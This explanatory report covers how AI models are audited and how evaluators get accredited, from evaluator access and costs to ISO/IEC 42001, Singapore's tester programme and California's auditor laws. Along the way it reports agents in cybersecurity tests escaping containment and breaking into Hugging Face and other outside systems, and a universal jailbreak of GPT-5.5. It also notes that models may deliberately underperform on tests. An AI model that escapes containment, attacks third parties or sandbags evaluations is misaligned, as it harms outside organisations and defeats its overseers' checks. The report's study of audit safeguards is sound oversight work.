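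| Several versions of a model for a few weeks, with safeguards switched off and reasoning visible | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take more skill to bring out; gaps between company documents and practice |
| Some internal states, training logs, company records and staff interviews, over months | The company's own tests give the results it reported, and it followed its release rules | Problems in systems the auditors didn't sample; secret training runs |
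| All models and records, over several years | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| Continuous access, with checks built into the hardware | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it would like to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought audits lasting a few weeks were already feasible, and they expected audits lasting months to become feasible by the middle of the year. They thought the two deepest levels of auditing still needed research. At the time, most evaluators had the same access to models as ordinary users.

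Switching off the safeguards lets an evaluator tell whether a model lacks a capability or a filter is blocking it. If a chatbot refuses to write an attack program, the model may be unable to write one, or a filter may have stopped it. If a filter stopped it, someone who gets around the filter could use the model to write the program.

A model's internal states are the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. An evaluator who can read them may find signs that the model is deliberately doing badly on a test, even if its answers don't show it. Methods for detecting this are still experimental, so a laboratory would struggle to validate one the way it validates a method for measuring lead.

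Some claims are about the company rather than its model, and an evaluator can check them only against the company's records. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 report covered whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. It relied on internal test suites, monitoring and a survey of how the company used its models, which an evaluator could not have obtained by questioning Claude. METR had seen some of this material through other work with Anthropic, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

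Records can also show which models a developer has. A developer usually runs several at once, some of them only for its own staff and with fewer restrictions, so a good test result for the public model is weak evidence about the others. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Even limited early access can help an evaluator. Seeing OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent before its release in July 2025 helped staff at the US government's AI testing centre understand how the system was built. They later found two security flaws in the released product. They first thought attackers couldn't use the flaws, but after further analysis they built an attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

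### Computing power and staff

Testing one model with ten attempts at each of 79 puzzles takes 790 runs, and repeating the test with different settings adds more. Developers often supply the computing for such work. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but its *Featured Research* acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens (the units in which developers meter a model's use). If a developer limits the tokens, it also limits how many attempts METR can make.

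Evaluators also need computing power to analyze the results. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, after exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later extended this to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. An accreditor could reasonably ask a facility that works this way to have people recheck a random sample of the agents' conclusions.

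A facility needs different experts for each kind of danger it tests for. According to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026), the GAO asked a bomb squad commander whether a device would work. He could not have judged the plans for attacking the electrical grid. Few evaluators can employ every specialist they might need. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes the field as a handful of small groups, most of them nonprofits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators form consortia or subcontract.

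They also give rough prices, which they call very uncertain. An audit lasting a few weeks to a few months might cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a deeper one lasting several months might cost $1 million or more. Continuous access could cost several million dollars a year.

### The American and British institutes

The US government's testing centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026). That puts UK AISI's budget at roughly $80 million. At Brundage and colleagues' prices, the American centre's entire budget would pay for between 16 and 33 of the cheapest audits a year, or at most ten of the next level up.

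The American centre, long called CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). One director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is now acting director. By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and Congress was asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this could lead the centre to soften its findings, while others think it could bring more money.

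The centre's access to models has also become harder to follow. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would hand over new models for testing before release. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the details disappeared from the department's website within a week.

### Keeping weights and findings secret

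A facility with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run and examine the model without the developer's help. Anyone who steals the weights can also run the model, and can do so without its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen. A small nonprofit would presumably find it harder than those companies to protect the weights.

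Evaluators can avoid this risk by working where the weights are kept. METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to a three-week pilot at OpenAI that ended in August 2026. Both had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, according to Soni and Mehraj in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. An accreditor would then have to watch evaluators work in the developer's building, as UKAS does when a laboratory works at customers' premises.

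Findings can be as sensitive as weights. The GAO had a "rigorous internal debate" about whether to publish its findings at all, said Kevin Walsh, one of its directors. It withheld the prompts and didn't reveal which chatbot gave which answers. As a result, other testers can't repeat the work, and developers may not know what to repair. Anthropic asked the GAO for more detail to reproduce the results, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. METR and Redwood instead gave OpenAI a full 61-page report and published a broad summary. A facility could do the same as a general rule, provided that somebody besides the developer also gets the full report.

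### Models that reached outside systems

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be working on a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), about 1,200 agents should have been isolated from one another, but around 700 took part in the attack. They copied private code from Hugging Face and gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had also got out of supposedly sealed cybersecurity tests and into the systems of outside organisations.

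On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described two further incidents, both at outside evaluators. In one, the testing company Irregular meant to run hacking exercises without an internet connection but misconfigured the environment. The fictional target shared its name with a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into that site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. OpenAI says the model got internet access because of the misconfiguration, not through a sophisticated escape.

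UK AISI had connected its test to the internet so that models could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the safeguards against hacking to measure the models' underlying ability. The settings that made the test realistic also made it more dangerous to other people. UK AISI recorded 19 events in which models went beyond the practice networks, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's models. It had specified which networks the models could attack, but not how they could use the internet, and it considers this omission a possible cause.

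Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models, then resumed them with new requirements for the organisations that run high-risk tests, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*.

### What an accreditor would have to inspect

An accreditor would have to inspect the safety of a hacking test as well as its accuracy, because a misconfigured test can damage a stranger's website, while misconfigured equipment in a water laboratory gives a wrong reading. The accreditor could start from much the same list that OpenAI planned to review after the incidents: how its outside testers handle isolation, passwords, monitoring, stopping a test and reporting incidents.

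To assess containment, an assessor should test the connection and give little weight to the model's instructions about it. Irregular's models had instructions saying they had no internet access. The assessor could ask staff to run a harmless program inside the test environment that tries to contact an outside address, and check that they repeat this after every settings change. She could also check that fictional targets have names nobody can register, and that the environment contains no working passwords for real systems. If a test needs the internet, the facility should record who approved the connection and which sites the model may reach, and block all other sites.

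Monitoring is easier to judge by testing it than by reading documents. UK AISI's test began on 25 July, and its staff identified the activity on 28 July, after security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. Depending on when the activity began, it may have gone unnoticed for up to three days. An accreditor could have the harmless program run unannounced and measure how long the staff take to react.

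UK AISI then stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour. Before a test starts, a facility should decide what would make it stop the test and who can give the order at any hour. An assessor can watch a drill of this procedure. Switching off the model may not be enough if it has opened accounts or left programs running elsewhere, so the drill should include finding and removing them.

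UK AISI told OpenAI about the incident on 3 August, six days after identifying the activity. An accreditation programme could set a deadline for facilities to tell the developer, the accreditor and anyone whose systems the model reached. FedRAMP gives its assessors 48 hours to report a change in foreign ownership, and an attack on a third party's system seems at least as urgent. The accreditor would also have to treat promptly reported incidents more leniently than hidden ones, or facilities would learn not to report them.

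### Legal protection

One of the four companies suspended a GAO investigator's account after the testing ended. A private researcher who deliberately got past a chatbot's safeguards might also fear a lawsuit. OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* offers some protection. The company promises to treat good-faith security research as authorised under the US computer crime law and not to sue over accidental breaches of the policy. In return, researchers may test only the systems OpenAI specifies and must keep their findings confidential until OpenAI releases them, which it aims to do within 90 days.

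OpenAI can waive its own legal claims, but not those of someone whose website a model attacks during a test. The evaluator and the developer would need to agree beforehand which of them pays for such damage. Brundage and colleagues want developers and legislators to protect auditors who act in good faith, but only if they follow established good practice, so that victims can still claim against careless ones. Accreditation could be evidence that an auditor follows such practice. An accreditor could also require evaluators to carry insurance, as the payment card council does, though a small nonprofit might struggle to afford cover for hacking tests.

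### Time before release

In April 2026, UK AISI tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Within six hours, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a way round the safeguards that works across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this. But UK AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration before the launch, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

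This resembles the patch problem with encryption modules, except that the repair comes just before release. If the schedule allows only one round of tests, evaluators can find faults but can't check the repairs. When a developer won't allow a second round, an accredited report should at least state that the released version differs from the one the laboratory tested.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

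Evaluators who work inside a company can follow a model through its training instead of waiting for a finished version. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in evaluators with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same.

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. In their letter, the evaluators had asked developers to avoid that kind of commercial tie.

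METR's arrangement with Anthropic is stronger. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have weaker terms. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

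OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of these agreements, and the blogger thezvi quotes the terms of the others in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them | Six people for four months; two public reports |
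| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

These terms give evaluators much less access than an employee has. Apollo Research's team may talk freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved, and no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may say when OpenAI has declined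 to confirm something. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to talk to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

Employees may be wary of talking to outside evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of the three believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

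According to thezvi, none of the four engagements checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR's access at Anthropic could support a conclusion about whether Anthropic follows its own, but METR's six people may not have time to reach one. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security consultant Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, and he expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with Anthropic's documents.

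## Accreditation programmes that already cover AI

Anthropic (2025) announced in January that Schellman, a certifier accredited by ANAB, had certified its AI management system to the standard ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate covers how the company manages AI, not any version of Claude.

Accreditation bodies have mostly moved into AI by extending their existing work. They already accredited certifiers of management systems, laboratories that test face and fingerprint recognition, and inspectors of machinery, and all three now deal with AI. Singapore has announced a newer type of accreditation for firms that test chatbots and other AI applications for weaknesses.

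### Certifiers of AI management systems

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should govern the AI it develops, sells or uses. The organisation writes a policy, sets objectives, assesses the risks of its AI systems and chooses controls to reduce those risks. It checks whether the controls work and corrects those that don't. Both a hospital that buys a chatbot and the company that trained the underlying model can apply the standard. ISO (2023) describes it as a way to manage risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications".

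A certifier audits the organisation in two stages. It first reads the documents to learn how the management system is supposed to work, then checks whether staff follow it. It returns for a surveillance audit every year and repeats the full assessment in the third year.

A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the certifiers. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for management-system certifiers (ISO, 2025). India's accreditation body for certifiers reproduces the clauses in a checklist, NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems. They also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience of auditing other management systems.

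The leader of an audit team must have trained under someone who has carried out at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Hardly anyone had done that many when the rule was published in July 2025, so three information-security audits can count instead for up to two years after the year of publication, which presumably means until the end of 2027. This exception was probably unavoidable, but some of the people leading AI audits will have learned the job on information-security audits.

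Strict conflict-of-interest rules bar a certifier from advising its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name, or outsource its own audits. But the client still chooses and pays the certifier, and the two agree on the audit dates in advance. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone under a similar arrangement. The certifier can make unannounced visits, for example to investigate a complaint, but it doesn't have to make any routinely.

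#### Who has accredited whom

UKAS began with a pilot. In September 2025, it named seven certifiers close to finishing the pilot and said 12 more had applications in progress. Its assessors were watching audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. In November 2025, BSI, the British standards body and a certifier, became the first to receive UKAS accreditation for this work. LRQA and ISOQAR, two other British certifiers, followed. The pilot is now over and UKAS assesses applicants through its ordinary operations, according to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*.

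Accreditation bodies in other countries do the same work. BSI is also accredited by the Dutch body, RvA, and since March 2026 by ANAB (BSI, 2026). The testing company SGS is accredited by ANAB and Singapore's accreditation council, according to SGS's *ISO/IEC 42001 certification*. UKAS has also accredited PECB to certify individuals as lead auditors for ISO/IEC 42001, so a certificate showing both "UKAS" and "42001" could belong to a company or an individual.

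Accreditation shows that somebody has watched the certifier work and found it competent and impartial. This is useful because firms can sell ISO/IEC 42001 audits without being accredited. BSI (2025) spoke of a possible "wild west" as firms rushed to advertise AI audits. BSI gains customers when buyers insist on accreditation, but there is a real difference between accredited and unaccredited certifiers.

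### Why the certificate says little about a model

ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't set an error rate. Suppose two companies sell chatbots that answer questions about medicines. One releases a new version only if at most 1% of its test answers are dangerous, and the other allows 5%. Both could get a certificate if they write their limits into their procedures, run the test before each release and keep the results.

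Under ISO/IEC 42006, the auditor must check that a company follows its own rules, that it has identified the controls required by its risk assessment, and that its management system is effective. An auditor could object if the second company had never considered what a wrong dose does to a child. But the company makes the risk assessment, and to dispute the 5%, the auditor would need to know what error rate is achievable and whether the test questions resemble those that patients ask.

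The certificate may also cover less of the company than a buyer assumes. The AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* says the certified "organisation" can be a single department. In November 2024, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced a certificate that covered four named services. One was Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers. Customers can't rely on that certificate for Amazon's other AI services. For Bedrock, it shows that Amazon manages the service in an orderly way, but not how any of the models will answer.

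Even within the scope, auditors see only part of the evidence. They work from samples, and must say so in the report. A client can also declare source code or raw data too sensitive to show. The certifier must then decide whether it can do an adequate audit without them, and refuse to go ahead if it can't. The AIQI Consortium adds that a new company may be able to get a certificate before it is fully operating, if it can show that its procedures and policies exist. At that point there may be few records of how the procedures work in practice.

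Surveillance audits can be a year apart, and developers release new models more often than that. An auditor can check that the company has a procedure for testing each release, but the AIQI Consortium knows of no widely adopted standard for keeping a model's performance consistent when a company retrains it.

Anthropic's certificate shows how little these audits can predict. Certificates normally last three years, so unless Schellman withdrew it, this one was in force when Claude models got out of supposedly sealed tests and into other organisations' systems. That doesn't make the certificate wrong, because the audit was not meant to test whether a particular model would do this. An auditor would have asked whether Anthropic had a process for assessing such risks and responding to incidents, and Anthropic may well have had a good one.

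ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to state that it doesn't authorise the company to label its products, processes or services. Under the general rules for certifiers, a company may mention its certified management system on packaging or in accompanying material, but may not imply that the product is certified.

### Laboratories that test biometric systems

A laboratory that tests face recognition can say much more about a particular AI system. NVLAP accredited the Australian laboratory BixeLab to measure whether such systems work equally well for different groups of people. BixeLab was the first laboratory in the world accredited to use the 2024 standard for this, ISO/IEC 19795-10, according to Biometric Update's *BixeLab accredited by NIST for biometric bias testing*. The accreditation was due to expire on 30 June 2025, so a client should check BixeLab's current scope of accreditation.

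In France, the national accreditation body COFRAC has accredited CLR Labs to ISO/IEC 17025. According to Biometric Update's *CLR Labs wins ISO 17025 accreditation for biometrics testing across EU*, the scope covers the accuracy of face recognition and two kinds of attack. In a presentation attack, someone shows the sensor a fake, such as a photograph or a silicone fingerprint. In an injection attack, someone bypasses the camera and feeds a false video into the software. Each kind has its own standard. A system that detects every presentation attack could still accept a false video, so a buyer has to check which kind the laboratory tested.

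#### What makes these tests accreditable

The laboratory knows who its volunteers are, so it can check whether the system recognises them correctly without relying on a reviewer's opinion of a transcript. The main types of error have settled definitions. A false non-match is a failure to recognise the right person, and a false match is the acceptance of the wrong one.

The uncertainty is also easy to work out. Suppose a system fails to recognise 10 of 500 women and 25 of 500 men, with one attempt each. The rates are 2% and 5%, and the standard error of the difference is

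√(0.02 × 0.98 / 500 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 500) ≈ 0.012

or 1.2 percentage points. The difference of 3 points is about two and a half times as large, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 100 people in each group, the same rates would give a standard error of 2.6 points, and the laboratory couldn't tell whether the system treats men and women differently. An assessor can check this calculation and ask how the laboratory chose its volunteers.

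Tests with fakes allow a similar calculation. If a system rejects all 150 presentations of one kind of mask, the laboratory can say with 95% confidence that the system would accept fewer than about 2% of such presentations. The figure applies only to that kind of mask. It doesn't cover a better mask made later, much as a test of a chatbot's safeguards doesn't cover a new kind of jailbreak.

Accreditation for these tests shows that the laboratory can measure error rates properly, not that the rates are low or equal across groups. BixeLab could correctly measure and report the bias of a badly biased system. The error rates also depend on the matching threshold, the degree of similarity at which the system declares a match. If an airport raises the threshold to keep impostors out, the system will turn away more genuine travellers, possibly more from one group than another, and the laboratory's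 figures will no longer apply. The test also can't determine whether the police should use the system on a crowd.

### NVIDIA's inspection laboratory

ANAB has accredited the NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab to inspect robots, vehicles and other machines that use AI. The laboratory belongs to NVIDIA, the largest supplier of AI chips, and serves companies that build such machines with Halos, NVIDIA's own package of safety hardware and software. ANAB (2026) calls the laboratory its first accredited inspection programme for the safety of physical AI. The accreditation predates the June 2026 announcement, since ANAB (2025) had reported an expansion of the laboratory's scope a year earlier.

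For autonomous forklifts, cranes and mobile robots, the expanded scope lists IEC 61508, on the functional safety of electronic systems, and ISO 13849, on the safety-related parts of a machine's controls. Tractors and harvesters have two further standards of their own. For humanoid robots and autonomous surgery, the scope lists only IEC 61508.

An inspector who applies these standards to a forklift might check that it stops safely if a camera fails, or that a single broken component can't disable the brakes. These checks are valuable, but most have little to do with machine learning, because the standards grew out of concern about hardware faults and mistakes in conventional software. A forklift can meet such requirements and still drive into a worker, without any component failing, because its vision model classified her as a stack of boxes.

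#### How independent the laboratory is

ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, allows different degrees of independence. Its 2012 edition, which was current when ANAB expanded the scope, defines three types:

| Type | Position of the inspection body | Whom it may inspect for |
|---|---|---|
| A | Independent of everyone who designs, makes, supplies or uses the items it inspects | Anyone |
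| B | A separate part of a company involved with those items | Only its own company |
| C | Part of a company involved with those items, with safeguards to keep inspection apart from other work | Its own company and others |

Type C is the best fit for NVIDIA's laboratory. The laboratory can't be Type B because it works for other companies. It would also struggle to qualify as Type A because its inspectors appear to examine machines that contain NVIDIA's own product. Riccardo Mariani, NVIDIA's vice president of industry safety, said the expanded accreditation was about evaluating how partners' technologies integrate with Halos. NVIDIA could still argue for Type A on the grounds that the item under inspection is a customer's forklift, which NVIDIA doesn't make.

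ANAB's announcements don't give the lab's inspection body type, and neither does ANSI's longer version, *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026). Customers can ask for the type or look it up in the lab's formal scope, where it normally appears. Both organisations describe the accreditation as advancing "independent assurance", which many readers would take to mean Type A.

A Type C laboratory can still be impartial, and NVIDIA's inspectors probably understand Halos better than any outsider. NVIDIA also has a stake in preventing injuries by robots that contain its computers. But it sells more computers when its customers' robots reach the market, and a strict inspection can delay them. ANAB's accreditation shows that the laboratory has met the standard's requirements on competence and impartiality. It doesn't remove NVIDIA's interest in the result, and it doesn't certify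 any robot. ANAB describes the inspections as a foundation for later certification, so a separate certifier may still review the robot. That review will be a better check if the certifier repeats some of the inspectors' work.

### Singapore's programme for testing firms

A bank that wants an outsider to attack its chatbot before launch has no simple way to tell a good tester from a bad one. Singapore aims to address this with the AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP), which Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, announced on 18 May 2026. The programme comes from the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, the government's media and technology regulator.

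The programme is for firms that sell testing of generative AI applications. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, the technical assessment compares the tests a firm claims to offer with published guidelines, such as IMDA's Starter Kit for testing applications built on large language models. The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reports that the kit covers five main risks, the tests to run for each, and how to interpret the results. The firm must also have a relevant track record, sound finances, and enough staff and systems to do the work. It must be committed to doing business in Singapore, and its declared line of business must match its abilities.

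The published criteria don't include independence from the client, a noticeable gap given that ISO/IEC 42006 has detailed rules against consultancy. At an event in May, Fion Lee-Madan of the testing firm Asenion said accreditation would let firms prove their competence, independence and consistency. Unless the final rules add an independence requirement, accreditation will be better evidence of competence than of independence.

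Firms pay nothing to apply or to be accredited. This helps small specialists, and it means the foundation doesn't depend on fees from the firms it judges. But the foundation promises to introduce accredited firms to customers and wants the industry to grow, so it may be reluctant to turn many firms away. Accreditation lasts 12 months, after which firms must reapply under the criteria in force at that time.

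#### The limits the foundation states

The foundation says its mark will show that a firm can carry out tests within a documented scope and support its findings with evidence, but won't guarantee that an AI system is safe. A test covers the system as it was on the day, and the foundation excludes later updates, new risks and problems that arise when the system connects to other software. The customer remains responsible for deciding whether to accept the remaining risk.

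These exclusions matter in practice. In a testing programme that preceded AI TAP, the firm Guardrails AI tested a chatbot that junior doctors at Changi General Hospital use to look up treatment guidelines and doses. If the hospital later replaced the underlying model or loaded new guidelines, the earlier test result wouldn't show whether the chatbot still gave the right doses.

It will also be hard to judge whether a firm tests well. Alex Leung, co-founder of the testing firm Vulcan, told The Straits Times that many testers may simply run public benchmarks or generic jailbreak prompts against a client's system. He thinks proper tests have to fit the application, its tools and its likely attackers. He is probably right, though Vulcan sells such custom tests. But the more a firm adapts its tests, the harder it is to compare its results with another firm's, and accreditors of water laboratories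 use such comparisons to check which laboratories get the right answer.

#### Whether it has opened

The foundation planned to open the programme in the third quarter of 2026. At the end of August, it still described the opening on its website as expected, invited expressions of interest and said it was refining the scope with industry. The website listed no accredited firms. It is unclear whether the programme opened on schedule.

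Several firms, including Ernst & Young, PwC, Resaro and Vulcan, have told the AI Verify Foundation they are interested. The foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) also refers to "pre-qualified" testers in the earlier programme, which had supported tests of 30 applications by May. Being in either group does not mean a firm is accredited.

In July 2026 the cybersecurity body CREST added an accreditation module with a confusingly similar name, "AI-Enabled Penetration Testing", to its standard for firms that test computer networks by attacking them. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* lists the first ten firms. The module covers whether a firm uses AI responsibly in its own work, so a firm could have it without ever having tested an AI system.

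### Britain's assurance roadmap

Britain has also considered accrediting AI assurance firms, but has moved more slowly. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* in September 2025, under Keir Starmer's government, which has since left office. That government promised to professionalise the field, improve skills and information sharing, and set up an innovation fund.

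The roadmap compared three ways to raise the quality of assurance, according to ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*. One was to certify assurance processes, but standards for those could go out of date quickly. Another was for UKAS to accredit the firms, which would give buyers a recognised mark of quality and a place to look firms up. ICAEW, an accountants' professional body, describes this option's reliance on international technical standards as its main drawback. The government seems to have started instead with the people who do the assurance. In June 2026 it launched a consortium on AI assurance with BCS, the professional body for computing, as Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reports.

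UKAS presents its work on ISO/IEC 42001 as support for the roadmap. The programme helps buyers of management-system certificates, but it does not give a bank a list of firms that can test its chatbot by attacking it, because the firms it accredits audit organisations.

### BSI's new assessments

On 14 October 2026, BSI launched three more AI services, described in Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. BSI's accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001 don't cover them.

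| BSI service | What BSI examines | Accreditation |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | A company's AI management system | UKAS, RvA and ANAB |
| Conformity assessment for high-risk biometric AI | A product's technical documents and its maker's quality system | None announced; BSI is not yet a notified body |
| Performance assessment for large language models | The answers of a finished application, such as a chatbot | None announced |
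| AI risk management assessment | How a company handles the risks of one product | None announced |

BSI's biometric service is a pilot, and until BSI becomes a notified body under the EU's AI Act, the service can only help manufacturers prepare for the legal assessment. The German testing company DEKRA is further along, since the Dutch accreditation body accredited it for the same kinds of biometric system in March 2026. But DEKRA hasn't announced that it is a notified body either, and accreditation alone doesn't make it one.

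The performance assessment comes closest to what a chatbot buyer wants to know, and is more informative about the chatbot than any management-system certificate. BSI tests the finished application, including the customer's data, instructions and safeguards, and can measure whether its answers are correct, relevant and free of abuse. But no accreditation has been announced, so the buyer has only BSI's word that its method works and that another laboratory would get a similar result.

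The risk management assessment is the easiest to misread. A company that passes gets a certificate and BSI's Mark of Trust for a particular product. BSI bases the assessment on ISO/IEC 23894 and NIST's risk management framework, which give guidance on managing risks but set no pass marks for a product's behaviour. A shopper who sees the mark could assume that BSI had tested the product and found it safe. BSI's accredited certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, must include a statement that it doesn't authorise any product label.

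## Laws on who may audit AI systems

BSI needed no permission to start selling its new AI assessments, and a firm without BSI's experience could have done the same. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, California is the first US state to regulate who may carry out AI audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and, from 2029, bans unregistered firms from doing certain audits. SB 813 lets the state designate auditors that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems as independent verification organisations (IVOs).

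Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, and SB 813 includes a clause stating this. A company can therefore still release a model in California that no outsider has examined.

### The registry under AB 1405

The ban covers only a "covered AI audit", which the text published as CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law on its AI. For example, California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A firm that checks whether OpenAI ran the tests promised in its framework would probably be doing a covered audit, but one that tests whether OpenAI's model can break into computers probably wouldn't, because it examines the model rather than the company's controls.

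The drafting history supports this reading. An earlier version of SB 813 defined a covered audit as an assessment of whether the AI system itself met state law's minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Legislators replaced that definition with the one about controls. The registry will therefore mainly list auditors in the narrow sense, and evaluators who only test models may never need to join.

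#### What a firm files

A firm registers with the Government Operations Agency and pays an annual fee, which may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. It gives its name and contact details, the California laws under which it audits, any certifications or accreditations it holds, and a description of itself and its services in no more than 500 words. It also files its standard operating procedure, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid. It may redact trade secrets.

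The agency publishes all this with a registration number and a prominent statement that California doesn't endorse the firm. The firm must show the number in its advertising and has 90 days to report any change that makes its entry materially wrong or incomplete.

California's law doesn't require the agency to check whether applicants are competent. It sets no exam or minimum experience, and a firm can register without accreditation. Registration therefore permits a firm to practise but reveals little about its competence, as it does for auditors of public companies. A knowledgeable customer could still use the published procedures to compare how two California auditors justify their methods. FedRAMP's register and the payment card list don't require assessors to provide such a justification.

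A registered auditor must follow "widely recognized industry standards" where appropriate ones exist. Few exist for auditing a frontier developer's tests for dangerous abilities. The agency may adopt its own regulations and professional standards, so it could make the registry's requirements stricter without a new law.

#### Independence

A registered auditor may not audit a company if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. A reasonable audit fee doesn't count. If Accenture wanted to sell Anthropic a covered audit, the agency would probably have to consider the two companies' joint business group.

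The firm also can't audit its own work, so a consultancy that designed a developer's procedure for reporting incidents can't later judge whether that procedure is sound. The firm can't assign anyone to the audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

The rule on auditors going to work for a client is weaker. An individual may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client while taking part in the audit. Earlier versions of the bill would also have banned auditors from accepting such a job for 12 months after finishing. The final text lets them seek one as soon as the audit ends, which gives an auditor who hopes to work for the client a reason to be agreeable during the audit.

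The members of the audit team must together have the necessary skills, including any special expertise the subject requires. The firm itself decides whether the team meets this requirement, and the agency would probably look into that decision only after a complaint.

#### The report

The auditor's report must give the audit's scope, its results and the evidence for them. It must describe any deficiencies and, where appropriate, ways to fix them. It must also cover whether the company followed its own safety standards, as far as those fall within the scope. The auditor signs and dates a statement that the audit complied with the law.

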